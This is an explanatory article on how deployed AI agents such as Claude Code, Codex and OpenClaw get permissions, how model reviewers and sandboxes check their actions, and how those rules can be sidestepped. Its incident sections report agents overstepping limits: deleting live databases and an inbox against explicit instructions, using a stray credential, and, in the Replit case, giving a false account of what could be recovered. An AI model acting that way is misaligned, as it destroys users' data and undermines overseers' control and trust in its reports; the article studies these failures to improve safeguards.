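# Discretionary permissions and case-by-case exceptions for deployed AI agents

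## What are permissions, exceptions and discretion in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, choosing its own steps as it goes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for any system that combines a language model with ordinary software to call and run external tools. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the most closely studied kind; others read email or operate a web browser. Agents work with their users' files and accounts, so someone has to decide which actions to allow, and that decision is called a permission.

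A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and the input for it, such as a command to run. A conventional program reads the call, checks whether it is permitted, and then executes or refuses it. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, a call goes through up to six steps in a fixed order. Scripts installed by the operator run first and can reject the call. The program then applies rules that deny calls, rules that require asking first, the session's permission mode (a general setting for how much the agent may do without asking), and rules that allow calls. If none of these steps decides the outcome, the call goes to a function written by the developer, which can ask a person. The program, rather than the model, enforces these permissions. Anthropic notes that an instruction in the prompt affects what the agent attempts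 but not what the program allows.

Even a small request can require an agent to check what it has permission to do. Programmers keep code in Git, a system that records the versions of a project and lets people work on separate lines called branches. A branch can exist as a local copy on one person's computer and as a remote copy on a server the team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies, which are routine to delete. Deleting remote branches can permanently destroy a colleague's unfinished work if nobody kept another copy.

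### Capability, permission and intent

The agent can delete the remote branches if the computer holds a login that the server accepts for deletions. It has permission to do so if the rules allow it or, when the rules require the agent to ask, if whoever answers approves. Neither the login nor the rules show what the user meant.

Codex controls capability and permission separately. According to OpenAI's documentation as of late 2026, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI says that in Codex these limits also apply to programs the agent starts, including Git. Inside a sandbox with no network access, the remote deletion fails whatever anyone approves, but so does every legitimate upload. Once someone allows access to the server, a limit on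 network destinations can't block deletions without also blocking uploads. The older security principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, suggests giving the agent a login that can read the shared branches and add to one of them but cannot delete any.

An agent's permissions can allow actions the user did not intend. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent changed other projects too, without breaking any rule. This is overreach, an action outside what the user authorized, even if it was meant to help with the task. Users can also want actions that an agent should not be permitted to take, which matters for agents that serve the public. Michael and Roesner give the example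 of a customer service agent, whose permissions must not depend on a customer's wishes because a malicious customer could then use it as a proxy.

Anthropic lists four reasons agents overstep: excessive initiative, honest mistakes about an action's scope, prompt injection (instructions an attacker has planted in a file or web page), and a model pursuing its own goal. The branch deletion could be excessive initiative or an honest mistake, and the command alone would not be enough to tell which. The cause hardly matters for the permission check, since blocking the call is the defense in every case.

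### Standing permissions, runtime permissions and exceptions

A standing permission is a rule set in advance that allows or forbids a class of actions, or requires the agent to ask first, such as "ask before any upload to the server". A runtime permission is a decision on one proposed action while the agent is working, such as approving a particular deletion.

An exception permits an action that the standing rules would otherwise block or send for approval. People can write exceptions in advance or grant them on the spot. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate AI model allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user, has both kinds. Anthropic supplies some in advance, such as one for installing software packages that the project already lists. Users grant others through their written instructions. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026, "force-push this branch"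 authorizes a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "clean up the repo" does not.

Some rules allow no exceptions. In Claude Code, auto mode has hard blocks that no user request can lift. In the ordinary rule lists, a deny rule also overrides any allow rule, however specific. An administrator who denies a whole family of commands therefore cannot use an allow rule to permit one harmless command in that family.

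### Who decides, and what each can know

The vendor, an administrator, the user and a model reviewer may each help decide whether the agent deletes the branches, but none of them has all the relevant facts.

The vendor writes the default rules, knowing about accidents across many sessions but nothing about this particular team. When auto mode appeared in March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison published its built-in rules in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). One blocks "deleting remote branches" unless something clears it. Another lets the agent delete local files within the project, but not irreversibly destroy files that were there beforehand. So Anthropic already had a general rule for the branch case. But general rules fit unusual cases poorly. Michael and Roesner imagine a vendor's rule that lets passport details go only to recognized airlines. It would fail both the customer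 of a small specialist travel service and the person who never wants those details shared.

An administrator knows which servers are in live use and which repositories belong to the company, and can impose denials that individual developers cannot override. But administrators write their rules before the task exists, and only the user knows what they meant by "old branches". Users, however, may not know what a command will do or whose work a branch holds. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they expected.

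A model reviewer sees only what its designers give it. As of November 2026, Anthropic gives Claude Code's own reviewer the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's written instructions. It withholds the results of the tool calls, because an attacker could hide instructions in them, and the agent's own prose, because an agent can generate persuasive excuses. These precautions are sensible, but they limit what the reviewer can check. In the branch case, it never receives the list of branches that the server returned, so it cannot check whether the agent's pattern matches a colleague's branches.

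### One request, three kinds of check

A fixed rule treats the same command text the same way every time, but it can block too much or too little. For example, the usual command for deleting a remote branch begins with `git push`, as does an ordinary upload. A rule that denies `git push` blocks every upload along with the deletion, while a rule that allows all Git commands lets the deletion through without notifying anyone. A narrower rule is possible, but such rules match the text of a command, and the same operation can be written in another way. Anthropic warns that a rule against `git push` misses `git -C . push`.

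Prompting the user lets the person who knows what the request meant check the command. In Claude Code's manual mode, as of November 2026, the user sees the proposed command and chooses whether to proceed. They can decline with a comment such as "local copies only", which would clear up the misunderstanding. This works if the user notices that the command applies to the server. If the command uses a pattern instead of a list of names, the user also has to work out which branches match it.

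The model reviewer in auto mode checks first for a hard block, then for a soft block, then for a written exception, and finally for explicit intent, which means a message from the user that directly and specifically describes the action. An exception or explicit intent can clear a soft block. Deleting remote branches matches a soft block. No exception applies, and "clean up old branches" is too general to count as explicit intent, so the reviewer should block the call. The agent then receives the reason and can clean up the local copies or ask the user. If the user had written "delete the remote branches old-login and old-search", the reviewer should have allowed the call. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the program denies the action, which security engineers call failing closed.

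Any of these checks can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive blocks an acceptable action, such as deleting the remote branches when the user did want them gone. A false negative allows an action that should have been blocked, such as deleting those branches when the user meant only the local copies. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 ought to be blocked, and a reviewer blocks 8 of those 10 along with 5 of the other 990. The reviewer's false negative rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, and its false positive rate is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%. The 20% is a share of the 10 actions that ought to be blocked, so the reviewer wrongly allowed 2 of the 1,000 proposed actions.

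Tuning a reviewer to block fewer safe actions usually makes it miss more dangerous ones, and vice versa. Anthropic built auto mode with a quick first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets a few more dangerous actions through. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, since a needless block often means one retry, while wrongly deleting a branch may destroy a week of a colleague's work.

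### Why permissions cannot all be settled in advance

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that it is impossible to write every rule beforehand and leave no decisions for later, partly because an agent's plan changes during the work as new sub-goals appear and outside conditions shift. When the user typed "clean up old branches", remote deletion was not under consideration. It became a possible step once the agent had listed what was on the server.

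They also argue that a list of forbidden commands can't capture what a command means in a particular project. For example, whether an agent can safely delete every file ending in ".tmp" depends on how the project uses those files. The user's request doesn't always supply this information either. "Fix this bug" doesn't settle whether most borderline actions are allowed, and a more capable model would not help when only the user knows the missing fact.

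These arguments show that rules will always leave some cases uncovered, but rules can still be useful. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that a program can check a rule such as "read only files in this folder" instantly and without ambiguity. A model has a much vaguer question to answer when it must judge whether reading a system password file is relevant to repairing a web application. Similarly, Willison prefers sandboxes to model judgment because they restrict access deterministically.

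The leftover cases may also be few. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. A model reviewer handled the other 720 and denied 7. Counting actions understates the stakes, however, because the actions that leave a sandbox are the ones that can affect other people's systems.

### Discretion and arbitrary decisions

Discretion is the freedom to choose between permitted answers when no rule settles the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a precise account of it for a related problem, how people and models judge which of two AI responses is better. The judge has a set of principles, each of which may favor one response, the other, or neither. This leaves three possible cases. Under consensus, all the principles that favor a response favor the same one, and the judge has no discretion. Under conflict, at least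 two principles favor different responses, and the judge has to rank the principles. Under indifference, no principle favors either response, so the judge may pick either, and no known principle can explain the choice. The paper calls discretion in this third case unconstrained.

The scheme carries over to permissions if the two options are "allow" and "block". When an agent wants to delete a temporary file that it created a minute ago, every plausible principle favors allowing it or favors neither option. Principles conflict over the remote branches, because finishing the job the user set may favor deleting them, while protecting what nobody can restore favors blocking the deletion. Unlike a forced choice between two responses, a permission decision has a third option, which is to ask someone who may know more and leave the discretion to them.

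Discretion can be legitimate even when similar-looking requests get different answers. A decision is arbitrary when it differs between like cases for reasons unrelated to risk or authorization. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) observes that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on its destination. Among the practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 67% were less willing when the request did not fit the task. They also cared whether an action could be undone. Destination, environment, fit with the task and reversibility all bear on risk or authorization, so answers should change with them.

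Other influences fail the test. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a rush to deliver, but a deadline doesn't make a deletion safer. Familiarity is harder to classify. If an agent has handled twenty similar requests well, its user has some evidence about the next one and can reasonably relax a little. A user who stopped reading after twenty prompts has no such evidence, though the two approvals look identical from outside.

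The hard part of applying the definition is deciding which cases are alike. Suppose two users type "clean up old branches" and the agent proposes the same command to both. If one works alone on a private project and the other shares a server with forty colleagues, the cases differ, and the decision about whether to run it may differ too. To show that a decision was arbitrary, one has to show that it changes even when such facts stay the same.

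## How do current products grant and widen permissions?

Nobody is asked to approve most of an agent's tool calls. Whether a call needs approval depends on the product, its version, and settings that somebody may have saved months earlier, so the same command can run without asking on one laptop and stop for approval on another. Claude Code and Codex have similar safeguards, including a sandbox, written rules, a prompt to the user and a model reviewer. Both also have a setting that removes most of these safeguards.

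### What the sandbox settles

In Codex, the sandbox determines which actions need permission as well as what they can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, the agent starts with network access off, and on a local machine the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. Commands that stay within those limits run without asking for permission. If a command needs to write elsewhere or reach a server, the agent must ask to leave the sandbox. The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer.

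Claude Code's sandbox is optional and covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and the programs they start. According to Anthropic in November 2026, when the sandbox is on, its restrictions replace permission prompts by default, so sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the user has written a rule to ask before every shell command. A rule that names a particular command, such as `git push`, still produces a prompt. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that this kind of automatic approval cut prompts by 84%.

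Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in. By default, the agent can also retry a command outside the sandbox, where an existing allow rule may let it run without a prompt. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

### Rules, and who wrote them

Rules determine how products handle many of the calls that the sandbox doesn't resolve. As of May 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex can set rules to allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox, based on the words a command begins with. Claude Code applies its deny rules before any others. In every mode, it runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as listing or searching files, without a prompt unless a rule overrides this.

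The position of the asterisk in an allow rule can change how much the rule permits. In Claude Code, `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, while `git *` allows every Git command. Some programs run other programs, and a rule for one of these covers whatever it runs. Anthropic's example is `devbox run *`, a rule for a tool that sets up development environments. The rule also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Rules for Python have the same problem, since a Python script can delete files or start other commands.

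Claude Code can read permission rules from a file included with the project, so whoever maintains a repository can propose permissions to everyone who downloads it. In an interactive session, the program applies allow rules from this file only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies deny and ask rules immediately because they only add restrictions.

As of November 2026, users can install add-ons called mods, which run inside Claude Code and can answer permission checks. On a machine with no administrator settings and no company login, a mod can approve a call that the user's own deny rule would otherwise block.

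### From one approval to a standing rule

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user usually gets a prompt when no rule decides whether a tool call can run. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests. The user can answer "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" for `npm test *`, "yes, and switch to auto mode", or "no".

A plain "yes" approves the test command for one run. "Don't ask again" saves a rule in a file at the root of the repository that allows any command starting with the same words, and the rule applies to every later session there. The auto mode option approves the command and lets a model reviewer make most later decisions in the session. All three options let the tests run, which is all the user wanted at that moment.

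Saving a rule turns a one-off exception into a standing permission. For example, a user who only wants to upload some work might save a rule for `git push *`. In Manual mode, that rule would also let the agent delete a colleague's remote branch without a prompt. The user would have seen the pattern before accepting it, but might not have realized it covers deletions.

In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on the tool. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of May 2026, lists "don't ask again" as permanent for shell commands, per project and command, but as ending with the session for file edits, so the more powerful tool gets the longer grant. Claude Code limits the risk somewhat by offering the lasting option only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. It also splits chained commands into parts and saves rules only for the parts that need approval.

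Other prompts widen access in the same way. In auto mode, the program asks the user to approve the first read outside the working folder by the agent's file tools, and one of the answers allows all such reads from then on. Approving a plan can also change how the program treats every later step. In plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them, and the first option for accepting the proposal usually starts the work in auto mode.

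Wang and colleagues call the cumulative effect scope creep. They found that permissions in most products only expand during use, and that as of April 2026 only two of the 21 products they examined, OpenClaw and the administrator policy in the code editor Cursor, supported any narrowing. That seems too harsh on Claude Code, whose `/permissions` dialog now lists every rule with the file it came from and lets the user remove it. Their practical point is still right, because widening permissions takes one keypress in the middle of a task, while narrowing them requires someone to remember that an old rule exists and find it.

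When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* (May 2026) recommends widening the agent's permissions with narrow writable folders and precise command rules, rather than teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same requests. These are also standing permissions, but someone has chosen their limits deliberately, which is less likely when a rule is saved from an approval prompt.

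### Automatic review and the modes that skip checks

The session's permission mode determines what happens to calls that no rule has settled. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes in September 2026, and all six were still available in November.

| Claude Code mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files | The user gets a prompt |
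| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the working folder | The user gets a prompt |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands the model reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything, subject to the model reviewer | The program blocks the call and tells the agent why |
| Don't ask | Tools that someone approved in advance | The program denies the call |
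| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer | A short list still gets a prompt or a denial |

In auto mode, a model reviewer checks most calls that no rule has settled, other than reads and ordinary edits in the working folder. When the user enters the mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a rule for all Python commands, and restores them when the user leaves. A developer who had allowed every Python command therefore gets more checking of those commands after switching from Manual to auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force.

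Codex sends fewer requests to its reviewer because its sandbox already allows routine work. As of May 2026, OpenAI's list of requests that go to review included file edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites and certain calls to connected apps. Codex still needed the user's permission to operate a desktop application.

Anthropic has quickly made review by a model the norm in Claude Code. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. By late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Scripted runs still started in Manual mode, as did sessions in organizations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

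The bypass mode removes the reviewer as well. Deny rules and explicit ask rules still work, and Claude Code still asks before some catastrophic deletions, such as removing the user's home folder. In the terminal, it refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Recent versions let users turn off even this prompt, with a setting whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY". Anthropic says the mode offers no protection against prompt injection and is only for isolated environments such as containers. Users must accept a warning in their first interactive session in bypass mode. Claude Code saves the acceptance, so later sessions normally skip the warning.

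### How common broad permissions became

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, before the change of default, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a shell allow-rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The rules were mostly broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent.

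Anthropic doesn't state whether those two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. The wording suggests all users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had written a rule had written an almost unlimited one. If the percentages refer only to users with a rule, about half of them had. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

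These numbers come from Anthropic's own records, in a post arguing that auto mode should replace manual approval, so the company had a reason to make manual approval look bad. They also measure which settings people used, not whether any harm resulted. Anthropic recommends running bypassed sessions inside a disposable container, and the 25% figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones running on a laptop full of credentials. Still, the figures make it hard to treat Manual mode as a system in which a person approves each risky action. The payroll software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

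The August change probably reduced the number of sessions in which the broad rules take effect, but the rules remain in users' settings files and apply again whenever a user leaves auto mode.

### A consumer agent: Claude with access to Gmail

Consumer products offer simpler controls, but their effects can be harder to determine. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including the Claude chatbot, which they connected to a Gmail account. For each kind of action, such as creating a draft, the user could choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".

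With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser logged the call as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The log entry is stronger evidence than that reply, because a model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence. The researchers reproduced the result on at least three occasions in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. A draft is fairly harmless, and they had requested it, but the label implied that Claude would ask first, and the only stricter setting blocked the action altogether.

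On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which uses model review, would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The other products varied widely. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, permission to delete files in a folder stayed with the session and still applied when someone reopened that session.

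### What two surveys found

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, nearly all from research papers. They classified each by how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into a checkable rule, and how it enforces that rule. For example, if a user writes "never delete anything on the server", a language model might turn the sentence into a list of forbidden commands, and ordinary code might then check each tool call against the list. Michael and Roesner would classify the policy's specification as natural language, its derivation as AI-compiled, and its enforcement as deterministic.

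Six of the proposals accept policies in natural language, and five predict a policy from the request or its context without asking the user for anything. One lets users write their own code. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically and eleven express them in a formal language, but none does both while requiring little effort from the user.

Four of the five commercial agents offered a fixed set of permission choices, and ChatGPT's agent mode offered none. The products mostly enforced permissions by asking the user, and otherwise they usually relied on a model reviewer that users had little control over. The coding tools give users more control than the chatbots do. Claude Code users can turn auto mode off, and OpenAI lets Codex users rewrite the policy its reviewer applies.

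Most products let users change a permission later, while only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. Two of the other proposals automatically update their policies based on what the user allows or denies, with no way to prevent or reverse the update. They would therefore turn one-off exceptions into standing permissions.

Wang and colleagues' review was broader, covering 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins. As of April 2026, 16 of the 21 products let people configure boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked and 14 accepted written policies. None of the products used two ideas from the research. Eight papers proposed labeling data by how far to trust it, and five proposed "intent anchoring", which means automatically checking the agent's actions against what the user originally asked for.

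From this they concluded that no deployed product trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. That claim is now out of date, and it was already doubtful when they made it, because Anthropic had released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026. When auto mode's reviewer allows a call, the call runs without further review. One could still defend the claim on the grounds that auto mode works alongside deny rules and goes back to prompting after repeated blocks. The zero for intent anchoring is also out of date, because auto mode checks whether actions match what the user wanted.

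Their larger argument is that the industry's convergence on human approval shows that it is more reliable than a model's judgment. The counts can't establish this, because a product counts as having runtime approval if it ships the feature, however many users switch it off. Claude Code was counted at a time when a quarter of its interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Vendors might also choose a mechanism because it is easy to build or because it leaves responsibility with the user.

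A less prominent but seemingly more useful finding in the same survey is that who writes a policy largely predicts how firmly the software enforces it. Ordinary users tend to write instructions in plain language, which often work only if the agent's model follows them. Developers and administrators write configuration that a program or the operating system enforces.

### What administrators can fix in place

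Companies can take some of these choices away from their staff. Anthropic lets an organization deliver managed settings from its online console, and with few exceptions these override user and project settings. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, calls managed policy the only control of this kind that a user cannot unset. As of November 2026, an administrator can disable bypass mode or auto mode, or make Claude Code ignore every permission rule from outside the managed settings. A company can also require a prompt for particular connected tools, even in bypass mode.

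Setting a default mode restricts developers less than disabling a mode does. If an administrator makes Manual the default, developers can still switch to auto mode during a session. Administrators can also loosen permissions. The healthcare company Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

OpenAI has published part of the Codex configuration it uses for its own staff. It permits only two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that can write to approved folders, so employees cannot run Codex with full access. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The configuration therefore allows exceptions, but individual employees cannot remove the limits.

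### Whose access does the agent use?

All these controls govern how the agent uses an account, which is often the user's own. Soldani describes Claude Code as driving a browser through the user's logged-in sessions and connecting to outside services under the user's identity. Scheduled tasks can run with every credential the user has connected. Nobody has to set up a separate account, but the agent can then do almost anything its user can.

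Borrowed access also hides the agent from the services it uses. When the agent deletes a remote branch with the user's login, the server receives a valid request from an account allowed to delete branches, so it accepts the request and logs it under the user's name. Any limit on the agent has to come from the rules or the reviewer on the user's side.

An agent with its own narrower identity has a separate login with fewer rights than the user's. If that login can't delete branches, the server rejects the command however it is worded, even in bypass mode. The log can also separate the agent's actions from the user's. Michael and Roesner took a similar precaution by connecting the chatbots they tested to a Gmail account created for the experiment. That wouldn't suit someone who wants help with their own email, but a service can sometimes grant an agent limited rights over an existing account.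 For example, Wang and colleagues note that Google's agent development kit can use OAuth, a common system for giving an app a defined part of a user's access.

A narrow login protects little if the agent can also use broader ones. A cloud machine, for example, often has its own account, with rights unrelated to the task. As of November 2026, Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks an agent from logging in to cloud services with the machine's account or reading the machine's credentials. A sandbox that makes those credentials inaccessible protects more reliably, because it doesn't depend on a model recognizing the attempt.

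Somebody also has to choose the narrower rights correctly. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Otherwise, the new role would have allowed changes to anything in that account, even though Claude Code's own permission settings would have stayed the same.

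## What has gone wrong when permissions were too broad?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted two companies' live databases and started emptying a safety researcher's inbox. Another agent reportedly took an Amazon service offline for 13 hours. Nobody has reported that an attacker was involved in any of them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such overreach as a failure of authorization rather than capability.

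Permissions failed in three ways. Some agents had standing permissions much wider than their task needed. Some had instructions from their users that no software enforced. Others took a drastic step without needing a second person's approval.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live customers, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The agent's permission to experiment therefore also let it change live data.

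Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his approval, which he called a code freeze. The agent deleted the database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked why, the agent said it had panicked after some queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence, especially since the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, which he then did with Replit's rollback function. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The lasting damage seems to have been small, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

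Nothing except the agent's own model enforced the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin wrote there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit, and that the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. Accounts of the incident often mention that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the warnings didn't stop it. SaaStr connects those warnings to the freeze, whereas The Register quotes his remark about them after a complaint that the agent had filled a database with fictional people.

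Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad configuration that let a development task write to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

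### A safety researcher's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her real email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

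Yue later explained, in posts quoted by Willison (2026), that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the model can keep working. The summary left out her instruction. Her screenshots show the agent running a command to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and told it to stop twice more in the next two minutes, but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

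Yue had given the agent permission to delete mail when the first stage of the task only required reading it. That was too broad, although the agent would have needed the permission later if she had accepted the suggestions. The more basic failure was that her instruction existed only in the conversation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adds that a person who steps in once the agent is running may be too late.

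A permission rule enforced by a program would have survived compaction because it isn't part of the conversation. OpenClaw describes such a control in its documentation, but the documentation is undated, so it's unclear whether Yue could have used the control in February. The program ties each approval to an exact command and, by default, denies the command if it can't reach anyone for approval.

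Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her weeks of testing provided evidence about how the agent handled a small inbox, but they couldn't reveal a fault that appears only when a conversation grows too long. Others were less willing to leave the blame with her. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, cited the case at an industry conference in March and called for audits that establish who is responsible when an agent fails. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she objected to companies excusing themselves by blaming the algorithm. Crawford also said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which goes further than the command in the screenshots.

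### PocketOS and a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. A company called Railway hosted its data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created a Railway token, which works like a password for programs. He created it to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.

On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

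The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Railway had recovered the data by April 27.

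Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says that Railway never warned him how much the token could do, that every Railway token effectively has full access, and that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. He also says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere.

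The recovery suggests that Railway's backups were better than Crane feared, though he went more than 30 hours without knowing whether the data could be saved. Both sides are partly right about the tokens. Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane also wanted limits on the kind of operation. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, so a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete that system's data.

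A deletion through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but one through its API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, a change it announced on May 1 in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

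Crane had instead asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Railway's choice suits automated scripts that rely on their requests running immediately. It makes the data recoverable, but a company could presumably still lose its service until someone noticed and reversed the deletion.

Crane's case against Cursor rests partly on what he calls the agent's confession, which he treats as proof that the safeguards failed. Asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. The list matches the rules Crane says were in place but, like the Replit agent's explanation, it reveals little about why the agent acted. Even strict enforcement of the Git rule wouldn't have prevented the deletion, which was a web request rather than a Git command. When Tom's Hardware reported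 the recovery, it had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Amazon's Kiro and the missing second approval

The fourth case is the most disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, and its changes did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

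Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about it. The company also told the Financial Times that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

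In both accounts, the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that explains only why the deletion was possible. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete it. The default setting also reveals little about this case, because Amazon did not say whether Kiro asked. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

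That employee counted at least two outages, the second of which reportedly involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if an internal system failed.

After the December interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it considered the missing review part of the problem. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistakes as well as an agent's, so the new requirement is compatible with the explanation of user error, although The Decoder wrote that the two fit badly together. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covers access by agents.

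The following month, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone had deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

### Which change would have stopped each action?

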